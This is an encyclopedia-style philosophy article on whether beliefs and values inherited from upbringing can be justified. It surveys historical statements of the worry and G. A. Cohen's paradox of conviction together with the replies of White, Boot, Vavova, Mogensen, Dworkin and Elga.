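# Whether beliefs and values inherited from upbringing can be justified

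## What it means to inherit a conviction

An inherited conviction is a belief or value that a person holds, even after reflection, because of how or where they grew up. Religious faith is the usual example, but people also take political loyalties, moral views and philosophical doctrines from their families, schools and countries. Many of them could work out that a different childhood would have given them different convictions, for reasons that have little to do with which convictions are true. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, the question is whether someone who notices this should become less sure. A closely related question in ethics is whether a value is any worse for having come from one's parents.

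Philosophers on all sides grant that upbringing shapes belief, but they disagree about what follows. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing, for instance, what caused a belief with whether it is true, or a belief's having a bad origin with the believer's finding out about it.

### Early statements of the worry

In *Deliverance from Error*, an intellectual autobiography from the early twelfth century, al-Ghazālī recalled noticing in his youth that the children of Christians always grew up Christian, the children of Jews Jewish and the children of Muslims Muslim. He had also heard a saying of the Prophet that every infant is born with an original disposition, the *fitra*, and that its parents then make it a Jew, a Christian or a Magian (a Zoroastrian). Inherited beliefs lost their hold on him. The Arabic word for what he had escaped is *taqlīd*, which Richard McCarthy's 1980 translation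 renders as "servile conformism" and the version hosted by the Abigail Adams Institute renders as "mere authority".

Al-Ghazālī then looked for knowledge that was beyond doubt. He came to distrust his senses, then reason itself, and by his own account was a sceptic for nearly two months. He credited his recovery to a light that God cast into his breast, not to any argument. Afterwards he examined four groups of truth-seekers (theologians, philosophers, followers of an infallible imam, and Sufi mystics), confident that one of them had the truth. All four belonged to the Islamic world in which he was raised, which suggests how hard it is to search from a neutral starting point. He thought he could not return to conformist belief, because it lasts only while the believer doesn't know he is a conformist. He compared such belief, once recognized, to shattered glass that must be melted and reshaped.

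Montaigne made the point more harshly in *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, first published in 1580. He told his fellow Christians that they received their religion just as other people receive theirs, because they happened to live where it was practised, respected its age, or feared its threats. Other witnesses, with similar promises and threats, could have imprinted the contrary belief in the same way. "We are Christians by the same title that we are Perigordians or Germans," wrote Montaigne, who came from Périgord in France. He was criticising the believers, not Christianity itself. He held that a faith resting on birthplace is merely human and that real faith has to come from divine grace. Popkin (2022), in *Apology for Raymond Sebond by Michel de Montaigne*, accordingly treats the essay's scepticism as a path to faith.

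In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes observed that the same mind would develop a very different character if raised from infancy among the Chinese rather than in France or Germany. He inferred that opinions rest far more on "custom and example" than on certain knowledge, and he resolved to discard his own and take back only those that reason approved, even if they turned out to be the same ones. In the meantime he needed rules to live by, and the first was to obey the laws of his country and keep the faith of his childhood. He allowed that some Persians and Chinese might be as judicious as his neighbours, but he chose to follow the people he had to live with.

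In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill criticized people's complacency about where their opinions come from. He observed that people who distrust their own solitary judgment rely on that of "the world", by which each of them means his own party, church or class. Such a man doesn't worry that "mere accident" chose his world for him. A London Churchman, for example, would have followed Buddhism or Confucianism if the same influences had acted on him in Peking. Mill thought he could keep his opinion but should leave it open to challenge. Mill also thought that someone who has sought out objections from all sides has a right to prefer his own judgment to that of people who have not.

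In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce considered why people lose confidence in their opinions. He described a "method of tenacity", which consists in clinging to the opinions one has and avoiding whatever might disturb them. For example, a friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The method fails in practice because the tenacious man meets people who think differently, and in some saner moment it occurs to him that their opinions are "quite as good as his own". Societies can try to prevent such moments by having an institution teach approved doctrine to the young and keep rival doctrines out of reach. Peirce's psychological account explains why people waver when they meet other opinions, but it does not show that they should.

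### Irrelevant influences

Recent philosophers have tried to say what is supposed to be wrong with inherited beliefs. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's suspicion that he held one of his views because he had studied at Oxford, and offers a deliberately minimal definition. An influence is irrelevant to a person's belief when it has affected that belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her beliefs about gay rights, but it has no bearing on whether they are true. It does bear directly on somebody else's belief about where Elise comes from, so no kind of factor, whether genetic, social or historical, is irrelevant in itself.

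A factor can influence a belief by causing it, or in the counterfactual sense that the person would not have held the belief without it. Usually both are true, but one can hold without the other. Suppose a girl learns her creed from her grandmother, in a village where the school would have taught her the same creed a year later. The grandmother caused the belief, but the girl would have held it without her. Influence also doesn't have to produce similar beliefs. Vavova mentions the staunch atheist who might have been less staunch had his parents been less devout.

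An upbringing can explain a person's belief even when it is false that she would otherwise have believed something else. Suppose a woman's parents met only because both belonged to a small sect, and she now holds its doctrines. She believes them because of the sect, but without it she would not have existed, let alone believed something else. Vavova notes that philosophers often describe evolution's influence on belief in terms of what we would have believed had we evolved differently. But if natural selection had run differently, evolution might have "quit at slugs", leaving no creature enough like us to disagree with us, and someone could still reasonably worry about what selection has done to our thinking. Vavova also resists describing the whole problem as one of accident, because a belief that a person was bound to acquire can be just as open to doubt.

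Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, uses a narrower notion. A belief has what he calls a disconnected etiology, or causal history, when some of its causes are not evidence for it and the person would lack the belief, or hold it less firmly, without those causes *even given the same evidence*. The last condition matters because a different upbringing can also change the evidence a person has. Someone who grew up in the fourteenth century would not have believed in bacteria, but would also never have looked through a microscope, so the comparison need not disturb a modern believer in bacteria.

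This escape fails in Silva's main example, because Reggie has already done much of what Mill asked. He believes in God because of some philosophical arguments and because people around him report profound religious experiences. He has shared his reasons with many unbelievers and answered their objections reasonably, but they remain unconvinced. He then notices that reasons like his typically persuade people from religious communities like his own and typically fail to persuade people from other communities. He comes to know that if he had grown up in one of those other communities, he would not have believed, even with the same evidence. He has no particular reason to think his own community is the worse informed.

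Vavova distinguishes the question of which influences are irrelevant from the question of which irrelevant influences do epistemic harm. Her definition answers only the first. If it also made irrelevant influences harmful, it would rule out, without argument, the view that inherited beliefs are often justified. Irrelevant influences can hardly all be harmful, because every belief has some in its history, and a rule that condemned them all would leave no belief justified. Silva adds that further information can remove the worry about a belief's origin or even reverse it. For example, a woman who learned astronomy at home and then discovers that both her parents were professional astronomers has reason to become more confident in what she learned.

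### What an origin can show

It is a mistake to judge a claim true or false by where belief in it came from, and the quickest way to dismiss the subject is to call it an instance of this mistake, the genetic fallacy. Peirce pointed out that whether a conclusion is true doesn't depend on whether anyone feels an impulse to accept it. If Reggie concluded that there is no God because his parents gave him his belief in God, he would be reasoning badly. Most facts about a belief's history don't even make a person wonder whether the belief is true. In Silva's example, a hungry person goes to the food cupboard and sees cookies. Learning that hunger led them there leaves their belief about the cookies as well supported as it was before.

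But in rare cases, a belief's origin does settle whether it is true. A belief caused by the very fact it describes is true, and one caused by a fact incompatible with it is false. The more serious problem with the charge is that it addresses whether a belief is true, when the question was how confident to be in it.

Vavova sets out a better version of the dismissal, in the form of a dilemma, before rejecting it. A believer who lacks good reasons should drop the belief whatever its origin, while one who has good reasons still has them after learning where the belief came from, so the discovery changes nothing. She replies that the same reasoning would let people ignore evidence that should clearly make them less confident. Someone who learns that a hypnotist implanted their belief that Portland is the capital of Maine has learned nothing about Maine, but they should still be less sure of the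 belief, just as they should after opening an atlas, even an old one, that gives the capital as Augusta. Similarly, a reader who finds out that a favourite biology textbook is badly out of date should be less sure of what they learned from it.

Philosophers describe this difference as one between first-order and higher-order evidence. First-order evidence, such as the atlas, bears directly on the question at issue. Higher-order evidence, such as the discovery about the hypnotist, bears on how well one has judged the first-order evidence. Information about one's upbringing, if it is evidence of anything, is normally higher-order too. Reggie's pattern adds no new argument for or against God, though it may give him a reason to wonder how well he weighs the arguments he has. How seriously he should question his judgment depends on how much an upbringing resembles hypnosis, and the comparison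 is not obviously fair. The hypnotist planted the belief about Portland without regard to the evidence, whereas parents pass on many truths along with their errors and often give reasons for what they teach.

Roger White, whose 2010 paper on the subject Vavova and Silva both answer, distinguished between an origin that *blocks* justification from the start and the discovery of an origin that *undermines* justification a person already had. A case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* illustrates blocking. A card player believes that the top card of a shuffled deck is the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks. He turns out to be right, but he never had any justification, whether or not he knew why he believed it. The reader of the outdated textbook, by contrast, had good reason to trust the book and lost some or all of that reason when she learned the book's age.

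If an ordinary upbringing blocked justification, Mill's Churchman would be unjustified even before he thought about Peking, and so would a child who believed her parents about anything. That seems too harsh, since a child has little choice but to trust the adults around her and is mostly right to. Blocking is a more natural objection to indoctrination that bypasses reasons altogether. For other inherited beliefs, undermining is the objection to take seriously. It fits al-Ghazālī's image of the broken glass, because the trouble begins when the believer learns that he inherited his belief.

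### Priors and updating

Upbringing can also do its work earlier, before a person weighs any particular piece of evidence. Many philosophers treat belief as a matter of degree and measure it as a probability. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before taking a given body of evidence into account. When evidence arrives they update, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for doing so, is simplest in odds:

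odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Two hypothetical twin sisters, Ada and Bea, grow up in different adoptive families. Ada's family accepts some claim, and she starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 80 per cent. Bea's family rejects it, and she starts at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. Both then read the same report, and they agree that such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each multiplies her odds by three, so Ada reaches 12 to 1, about 92 per cent, and Bea reaches 3 to 4, about 43 per cent. Neither has ignored any evidence or miscalculated. Ada now believes the claim while Bea still leans against it, entirely because of their different upbringings.

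A second, independent report of the same strength raises Ada's odds to 36 to 1 (97 per cent) and Bea's to 9 to 4 (69 per cent), so both now think the claim more likely true than false. Ada's odds are still sixteen times Bea's, as they were before the first report, and they will stay so however many such reports the sisters receive. This hardly matters where strong evidence is plentiful, because both sisters end up close to certainty. On questions about God or the best form of government, the evidence may never be strong enough to outweigh their starting points.

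The example also assumes that the sisters agree about how strong the reports are. Upbringing may affect that too, by shaping a person's epistemic standards, or how they move from evidence to belief. In Vavova's illustration, one person values explanatory power above every other virtue in a theory while another ranks simplicity higher, so the same evidence could lead them to accept different theories. Permissivism is the view that both might be rational. Bayes' rule cannot settle whether they are, because it governs how odds are updated and places no condition on where the initial odds came from.

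### Beliefs and values

The claims discussed so far can be true or false. Vavova's definition depends on this, since it counts an influence as irrelevant only if it doesn't bear on the truth of a claim. But people also inherit values, such as a strong sense of family honour or a dislike of depending on others. If there are moral facts, "honour matters more than comfort" is a belief like any other, and an upbringing may have led someone towards the truth or away from it. If there are none, the value can't be accurate or inaccurate, so calling its source unreliable loses its usual meaning.

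Descartes treated inherited beliefs and tastes alike. He used both the child raised in France or among the Chinese and changing fashions in dress, which please us one year, look ridiculous ten years later and may yet come back, to illustrate the power of custom. But a taste in hats cannot be mistaken in the way a belief about God can. Someone who discovers that he likes a hat only because of the decade he lives in has no reason to think less of the hat. Valuing obedience because one's father did might be like the taste in hats or like the belief in the hypnotist's Portland example, depending on whether there is any fact about how much obedience is worth. Even someone who thinks there is no such fact can object to an inherited value because it clashes with other things they care about, or because they can no longer endorse it once they see how they came to have it.

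## The argument that inherited convictions are irrational

G. A. Cohen grew up in the communist movement in Montreal, became an uncompromising egalitarian, and remained one as a professor at Oxford. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the first of his 1996 Gifford Lectures, he asked how people can go on believing what they grew up believing once they know that they believe it because of their upbringing. He found it fairly easy to accept that upbringing shapes feelings, but its influence on beliefs worried him more, because people need grounds for what they believe. He constructed an argument that many inherited convictions are irrational, and he saw that it threatened his own egalitarianism.

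### The separated twins

Cohen imagines identical twin sisters separated at birth. One grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic, and after twenty years they meet. They argue, but neither gives way, because each has already heard the other's arguments and learned how to answer them. Then each realizes that if she had grown up in her sister's home, she would almost certainly hold her sister's religion. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their convictions, even though neither has heard a new argument. He admits that he would be in the same position if he discovered a twin who was raised in a politically moderate home and didn't mind limited inequality.

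The twins can still agree that Christianity is true until they meet a third sister, who is Jewish. All three can still believe in God until they meet a fourth, who is an atheist, and the meeting may weaken her confidence as much as theirs. Hardly anyone has a long-lost twin, but Cohen thinks an imaginary twin who disagrees should trouble a believer as much as a real one, provided the story is plausible.

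Cohen has in mind people who have thought about their beliefs, not people who merely repeat what their parents told them. He claims that upbringing explains the *difference* between the twin sisters' beliefs, and that in typical cases it explains all of that difference. Neither sister had better information or thought more carefully. He does not claim that upbringing explains everything either sister believes. Both may be Christians because they have drawn the right conclusions from the evidence.

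Cohen doesn't require the grounds for a belief to be scientific. Someone might believe in God because of a profound experience she cannot fully describe, and he doesn't object to that in itself. But if Catholic experiences tend to happen in Catholic homes and Protestant ones in Protestant homes, he thinks both groups should be wary of the beliefs those experiences seem to support.

A person who grew up believing that the earth is round might have believed otherwise if his parents had taught him differently. Cohen thinks this needn't bother the believer, because his grounds are overwhelming and a flat-earther has nothing to match them. The believer can therefore say, without appealing to his own upbringing, that the flat-earther's upbringing was defective. Cohen thinks that many Catholics, by contrast, would admit that Presbyterians have grounds as good as their own. So Cohen's argument applies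 only to people who would have believed otherwise if raised otherwise and who can point to nothing except upbringing that favours their side.

### Oxford or Harvard

Cohen's other main example comes from his own education. In 1961 he could choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate work in philosophy. One of his teachers at McGill University recommended Harvard, saying that its leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, could put Oxford's A. J. Ayer "in his pocket". Cohen had no opinion about which philosopher was better. He chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe was more exciting than moving to Massachusetts.

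At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask of any claim whether it was analytic or synthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic claim, because the meanings of its words are enough to make it true, and "Pediatricians are rich" as a synthetic one, because its truth also depends on how wealthy pediatricians are. Cohen enjoyed putting the question to people who made grand claims, such as that memory falsifies experience, and they often had no answer.

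In his second year Cohen read Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", which denies that there are any analytic truths. He didn't want Quine to be right, but he didn't want to reject the article merely because he disliked its conclusion. He worked hard at the arguments, read other philosophers on both sides, and decided that Quine was wrong. He still thought so when he gave the lecture.

But he also observed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he couldn't believe this was a coincidence. He thought students at both Oxford and Harvard found the local reasons especially impressive because they learned them from people they knew. So in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and going to Oxford is no reason to accept it.

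The philosopher Adam Elga gives a stricter version of the example in *Lucky to Be Rational*. His scholar chooses between the universities by tossing a coin and later learns that he would have encountered the same relevant evidence at either one. This rules out different reading as the reason the two groups disagree. Cohen doesn't rule it out, but his argument is meant to work even if the groups' reading did differ.

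### The premises and the conclusion

Cohen sets out his argument in three premises and a conclusion. Here *p* and *q* are rival beliefs, such as the twins' two creeds.

1. It is irrational to believe *p* rather than *q* if you know that you have no good reason to prefer *p*.
2. You have no good reason to prefer *p* if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds for *p* are better than someone else's grounds for *q*.
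3. Many people who keep an inherited belief in *p* realize, or could easily come to realize, that they do not believe it because they have better grounds than those who believe *q*. They believe it because their upbringing led them to, without supplying any better grounds.
4. Their belief in *p* is therefore irrational, and so, to that extent, are they.

Cohen calls the second premise "the Principle" and defends it briefly. He argues that a believer has to think her grounds make *p* more likely true than false, and that they can't do that if they make *p* no more likely than another person's grounds make *q*.

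This needs a qualification, because two people with different evidence can both have strong grounds. Suppose that *p* and *q* are the only possibilities and that they start out equally likely. One twin has evidence that favours *p* by nine to one, so she is 90 per cent confident of *p*. Her sister has independent evidence that favours *q* by nine to one, so she is equally confident of *q*. Neither has made a mistake. But once the first twin learns that her sister's evidence is as strong as her own, she has to count both, and because they cancel out, her confidence in *p* should fall to 50 per cent. The Principle is therefore plausible for people who know how good the rival grounds are, and these are the people Cohen is writing about.

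Cohen called the result a paradox because the premises look true and the conclusion seems to follow, yet most people are confident that the conclusion is false. We don't normally regard a thoughtful Presbyterian as irrational for remaining one. Cohen was "not sure that the argument is sound", but he thought there was a puzzle either way. We have to explain either where the argument fails, which he couldn't easily do, or why we don't notice that so many people are irrational. It would be surprising to find irrationality so common in beliefs that seem perfectly respectable.

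A review of Cohen's book in New Left Review calls the charge of irrationality "rather strained", because few people would call their own beliefs irrational just because an opposing case they haven't yet heard might be equally strong. Cohen would agree that few people would, since that is half of his paradox. The objection also doesn't apply to the twins, who have already heard each other's case.

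### Three challenges

Cohen considers three ways of resisting the argument or making it less interesting. One, which he calls the depth solution, starts from the fact that communities usually understand their own views best. Marxists and Catholics, for example, argue for their own views better than outsiders do. They can therefore dismiss a lot of outside criticism as superficial, as Cohen says he still can with attacks on socialism. If so, premise 3 is overstated, because people who grow up in a community often do have especially good grounds for its beliefs.

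Cohen accepts that this explains how equally intelligent and open-minded people come to hold opposite views, but he denies that it helps any of them decide what to think. A Catholic may see a deeper case for Catholicism than for Presbyterianism, but she has no reason to suppose that the case Presbyterians see for their own view is shallower than hers. She is like the twin with the nine-to-one evidence, who can know that her sister's evidence is equally strong without having examined it. Similarly, Cohen could be fairly sure that Harvard's case against the analytic/synthetic distinction was as deep as Oxford's case for it.

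Tougher-minded people might accept the argument and see no harm in it. They would say that religious and strongly political beliefs are suspect anyway because people hold them with so much emotion, and that rational people should give them up. Cohen calls this proposal "credal cleansing". He replies, with some hesitation, that most of us would then lose the convictions that give our lives structure, and that being irrational might be better than being dull. Even if he is right, the value of having convictions is no reason to think that any particular conviction is true.

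His other reply is stronger. Beliefs about the analytic/synthetic distinction involve little of the passion of religious or political beliefs, yet they follow the same pattern. Anyone who gives up beliefs because their origins are suspect will have to give up many theoretical beliefs and everyday opinions along with the religious and political ones.

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought this was a reason to reject the argument. In his example, two people see the same play. They agree about its merits and faults but give them different weight, so they disagree about how good it is. Both have reasons, which they admit are inconclusive. Barry saw nothing irrational in this, and if he was right, Cohen's standards of rationality are too high.

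Cohen answers that it depends on how the two playgoers explain their disagreement. If each thinks he is generally the better judge, both can comfortably keep their opinions, but then they are not in the same position as the twins. If they agree that neither is the better judge and that they differ only in background, Cohen finds it peculiar for them to go on disagreeing. This is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who finds the playgoers obviously reasonable, since Cohen is relying on the Principle that the example was meant to test. The example isn't decisive for Barry either, because an opinion of a play may be closer to a taste in hats than to a belief about God, and two people with different tastes have no disagreement to resolve.

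### Where the argument could fail

Martijn Boot (2015), in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, accepts that Cohen's conclusion follows from his premises but rejects the third premise. Strictly, the conclusion covers fewer people than Cohen suggests, because premise 1 applies only to people who *know* that they lack a good reason, while premise 3 includes people who could come to see this but haven't. A Presbyterian who has never thought about what she would have believed in another family isn't yet irrational by Cohen's standard.

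Premise 1 is a weak requirement. Cohen allows that a believer may have forgotten her grounds, or may sense grounds she can't yet put into words. She condemns herself as irrational only when she admits that she has none. Cormick (2019), in *Sobre el etnocentrismo y la paradoja de la convicción*, objects that people don't choose their beliefs, so telling the twins to stop believing is pointless. He asks instead whether they can rationally continue to assert their creeds, defend them and act on them. Premise 1 is less secure when put this way, because a person can have practical reasons for standing by a creed, such as keeping her place among family and friends. Cormick thinks such reasons can resolve the paradox, though he adds that they don't make the creed more likely to be true.

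*Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a philosophy blog post about Cohen's Oxford example, defends Premise 2. It argues that nobody can coherently believe something while thinking that the evidence as a whole fails to support it. A commenter replied that a belief may need only *sufficient* support, which its rival might also have. The blogger answered that someone who finds two rivals equally well supported should divide their confidence equally between them, though permissivists need not accept this.

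Differences in priors make the Principle harder to apply. If the twins' upbringings gave them different priors, cancelling out their evidence would return each sister to her own starting point, and one might still favour *p* while the other favoured *q*. Neither would have better evidence, and Cohen would presumably say that neither had a good reason for her preference. Anyone who disagreed would have to argue that a person can reasonably rely on a prior without having better grounds for it than others have for theirs.

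Much of the dispute concerns premise 3. According to the blog post, Cohen might have judged Oxford's reasons to be better, all things considered. In that case he was lucky to go there, just as most people are lucky not to have been born into a society of flat-earthers. Cohen also saw that he could keep his belief only if he thought himself lucky, but the difficulty was finding a justification for thinking so that a Harvard philosopher couldn't match. Roger White also attacks this premise, since he thinks Cohen may simply conclude that anyone who disagrees has misjudged the evidence.

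Boot's best-known objection is that premise 3 confuses causes with reasons. The premise is that people believe *p* "not because" they have better grounds "but because" of their upbringing. Boot takes the first "because" to introduce a reason and the second a cause, and he thinks it is a fallacy to contrast them. But we often contrast the two sensibly. The sentence "The speaker left the stage because he felt faint, not because he had finished" is clear, even though feeling faint was a cause and finishing would have been a reason.

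In a note to the published lecture, which Boot quotes, Cohen said that upbringing causally explains why believers differ. It may do so directly, as when a father's kind or gruff voice makes a view more or less attractive. It may also do so through reasons, when a child hears certain reasons only because of who her parents are. Cohen can therefore grant that each twin has reasons. He objects that her reasons are no better than her sister's and so don't explain why the two differ.

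Boot also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gerald Gaus between what first produced a belief and what sustains it now. Upbringing may have produced Cohen's view of the analytic/synthetic distinction, but his later study of Quine's arguments sustains it, and only the sustaining cause matters much to whether he is rational today. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a belief simply because it began in childhood, but it is less effective against Cohen, who was writing about beliefs that have survived reflection. Boot grants later in his essay that upbringing can shape how people reflect and what they count as evidence, so it may also help sustain the belief.

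Premise 3 is also partly a claim about what believers think of their own grounds, and Boot says that few reflective believers would accept it as a description of themselves. Cohen defended egalitarianism so fervently that it is hard to believe he thought his reasons were no better than his opponents'. Boot is probably right about this, and it matters because premise 1 applies only to people who know that they lack good reasons. But it would be odd if believers could become rational just by denying that their opponents' grounds are as good as their own. Boot acknowledges that whether they *ought* to realize this is a separate question. Cohen could rewrite the argument to apply to people who ought to realize it, and the argument would lose little force.

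Boot argues that believers can justifiably think their grounds are better without being able to prove it. He thinks religious and moral views don't allow the kind of proof that settles the shape of the earth. Even scientists sometimes keep a theory despite objections they can't answer. Early followers of Copernicus, for example, couldn't explain why objects don't fly off a moving earth, a problem Newton later solved. Cormick replies that scientists can justifiably keep a fruitful theory in such cases because its successful predictions are evidence for it. He asks what the equivalent would be for a creed, and why the other side wouldn't recognize it. Cohen can add that the Principle requires only better grounds, not proof.

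Boot does better with Cohen's answer to Barry. Cohen allowed the playgoers to keep their opinions if each thought himself the better judge, and he contrasted this with a mere difference in background. But people acquire much of their judgment from their background, and one tradition may train it better than another. So a nurtured believer might also think she judges better than her rival because of how she grew up. She needs some evidence that her tradition trains judgment better, beyond the fact that it teaches what she believes.

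According to Boot's "asymmetry argument", a believer needn't give her opponent's evidence the same weight as her own when she can't see its force herself. Her own belief has survived her reflection, and she can't be certain that the rival belief would have done so if she had grown up with it. Hume, for example, gave up his childhood Presbyterianism. But Cohen claimed only that the twins would be overwhelmingly likely to have kept each other's religion if they had been raised in it. For real people, that likelihood depends on how often they leave their childhood beliefs. The twin raised with the rival belief has also thought about it and kept it, so her sister can't claim survival as an advantage.

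Boot's final objection is that the argument leads to absurdity. Harry and Harold both learn at Harvard that the analytic/synthetic distinction is false, while Gerald learns at Oxford that it is sound. After reflection, Harold and Gerald keep their views, but Harry comes to agree with Gerald. Boot says that Cohen must call Gerald irrational and Harry rational, although they believe the same thing. That isn't absurd in itself, since one person can guess what another has good reason to believe. Cohen also doesn't have to call Harry rational. He says that plenty of disagreements unconnected with upbringing are no more rational, and the first two premises of his argument don't mention upbringing. If Harry knows that his grounds are no better than Harold's, those premises apply to him too.

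Boot considers it irrational to be *convinced* of an inherited belief, in the sense of having no reasonable doubt, when equally capable people from other backgrounds deny it. Barry likewise thought such beliefs should be tentative. In an unpublished version of the lecture, Cohen called Barry's view "too modest" because he thought his argument, if correct, condemned tentative beliefs as well. He has a point in the example of the nine-to-one evidence. A twin who knows that the evidence is level, and has no other reason to favour either side, should be 50 per cent confident in *p*, which is too low for even a tentative belief.

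## The reply that origins raise no new problem

If Cohen's third premise is right, many reflective believers have only their upbringing to favour their side. Roger White, in his 2010 paper *You Just Believe That Because…*, doubts that upbringing is all they have. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments against the analytic/synthetic distinction and decided that they fail. If they do fail, he has noticed something that Harvard's philosophers missed, and that is a reason to prefer his view.

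A critic will object that Cohen can't rely on his disputed assessment of Quine to show that the assessment is sound. White thinks this objection would apply far too widely. As Vavova reports his reply, traditional arguments for scepticism also demand "something independent" of our reasoning, and nobody can meet that demand in general. We can't check that our memory is reliable, for example, without remembering how earlier checks turned out. White concludes that, unless we are to give up nearly everything we believe, it must sometimes be legitimate to "endorse our own reasoning from within". So when an irrelevant influence seems threatening, he thinks the threat comes from ordinary disagreement or from general scepticism, and the influence itself adds no new problem.

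White also observed that critics of inherited beliefs appeal both to chance and to inevitability. Cohen nearly went to Harvard, so his belief looks like a fluke. A child whose whole village shares one creed seems as if she could never have believed anything else. The two complaints are compatible, because a creed can be inevitable for anyone born in the village even though the child was born there by chance. But neither chance nor inevitability is a defect in itself. Someone who happens to glance out of a window and sees a fox has good reason to believe there is a fox outside, and nearly everyone is bound to learn that fire burns. The child's belief is suspect only if the villagers would have taught it to her whether or not it was true.

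### Disagreement under another name

White uses two cases, Correlation and No Correlation, to support the view that the problem of origins reduces to the problem of disagreement. In both, able philosophers disagree about some claim. In Correlation, their opinions line up with where they studied, such as Oxford or Harvard, and in No Correlation they don't. If upbringing posed a separate threat, someone who believes the claim should have more to worry about in Correlation. White doubts that she does, since equally able people reject her view in both cases.

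A correlation can even make disagreement less worrying. Suppose 60 of 100 philosophers reject a believer's view and 40 accept it, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right about such questions. If they judged independently, the 40 who accept the view cancel out 40 of those who reject it. Each of the remaining 20 opinions multiplies the odds against the view by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and together they multiply those odds by more than 3,000. But if all 60 copied one teacher and all 40 copied another, equally reliable one, there are only two independent opinions, one on each side, and the odds don't change. Knowing where the opinions came from therefore helps show how much independent disagreement there is.

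Mogensen (2016) defends a similar view in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*. Contingency anxiety is the unease people feel when they discover that a belief depends on arbitrary features of their background. According to his Disagreement Hypothesis, if such discoveries ever give us reason to doubt a belief, they do so because of what disagreement shows. This hypothesis seems to make our knowledge of the background influence irrelevant, and some cases of contingency anxiety apparently involve no disagreement, but Mogensen thinks it can overcome both difficulties.

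White had considered a case of the second kind. Suppose Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the analytic/synthetic distinction. White agrees that this should make Cohen less confident. Perhaps students give in too easily to their professors, or perhaps clever professors can make a strong case even for a false view. Either way, what would happen to the imaginary Harvard students may have happened to the real Oxford ones, and White thinks the problem is again one of disagreement.

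Defenders of this reply have to explain why these imaginary opponents matter when most don't. Anyone can imagine a person who rejects any given belief, and if that were enough to cast doubt on it, every belief would be in doubt. Mogensen's answer, as Vavova explains it, is that disagreement can be "arbitrarily absent". Suppose a ship carrying every member of a rival school of medicine sinks, and afterwards all the surviving doctors agree. The shipwreck removed the dissenters without showing that they were wrong, so the survivors should be no more confident than before. A dissenter whom someone has simply made up gives them no such reason for doubt.

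Vavova accepts that disagreement can be evidence of error even when it is only accidentally absent, but she denies that the problem of irrelevant influences reduces to the problem of disagreement. Even if every irrelevant influence came with some actual or possible disagreement, it wouldn't follow that the disagreement was what made the influence worrying. Disagreement and irrelevant influence also tend to be evidence of different kinds of mistake. When two people add up the same figures and get different totals, one of them has probably just slipped. Evidence of an irrelevant influence more often points to a systematic error, such as a bias that affects many of a person's beliefs.

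Her counterexamples involve no dissent. If an evil dictator has brainwashed everyone, the lack of disagreement should not reassure a citizen who finds out. Nor should other people's agreement reassure us if we all share the same bias. A defender of White could say that dissent in the dictator's country is absent only by accident, because people he hadn't brainwashed would have disagreed. That reply is harder to make about a bias that humans share in general. Hikers who all carry the same map have reason to doubt it when they learn that the printer put several rivers in the wrong place, even if they don't imagine another hiker with a better map.

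These examples are enough to refute White's claim that irrelevant influences matter only through disagreement. But the hikers know of a specific fault in their map, whereas someone who learns that she would have had another religion in another country may know of no fault in her upbringing. Her disagreement with people who grew up there may be most of the evidence she has that her upbringing was faulty. Mogensen's hypothesis concerns beliefs that depend on a person's background, so it doesn't cover beliefs caused by a bias that every human being shares. His narrower claim could therefore be right about most inherited convictions even though White's is too broad.

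Vavova also denies that any remaining worry must be general scepticism. White supposes that critics want believers to find independent evidence of their own reliability, but Vavova asks believers to revise their beliefs only when they have independent evidence that they are mistaken.

### Counting a good upbringing as luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a simpler answer in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996). If someone's upbringing inclined her towards a belief that her evidence supports, she can "count it as a piece of luck". A person raised to oppose slavery can be grateful for her upbringing and go on opposing slavery just as firmly.

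The answer fits Dworkin's wider view that nobody can undermine moral claims from a position outside morality. For example, someone who says that morality is empty because there is no God assumes that only a divine will could support it, which is itself a view about what makes things right or wrong. According to a review of his 2011 book *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin leaves explanations of why people hold moral convictions to anthropologists and psychologists, since such explanations don't bear on whether the convictions are true. On this view, only an argument about equality, and not Cohen's childhood among communists, could count against his egalitarianism.

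Dworkin is right that nobody can refute egalitarianism by describing Cohen's childhood. But by the same reasoning, the person whom a hypnotist taught the wrong capital of Maine could stay just as confident, and Vavova notes that Dworkin accepted this. Dworkin could have held a more moderate view, because people can have moral reasons to distrust a moral upbringing. Suppose a planter whose income depended on slavery taught his son that it was harmless. The son can see that this income gave his family a motive to ignore others' suffering. He relies on moral ideas to see this, but he doesn't need to have already decided that slavery is wrong.

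### Coin tosses and standards

In *Lucky to Be Rational*, Elga defends a more limited right to call oneself lucky. He uses coin tosses to make the irrelevance of an upbringing obvious. Fred's parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood, and Fred learns that in the other he would have reached quite different political views on essentially the same evidence. Jack and Jill are twins raised together with the same evidence about God. When they were infants, their parents tossed a coin to decide which twin would get a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. Jill now believes in God and Jack does not.

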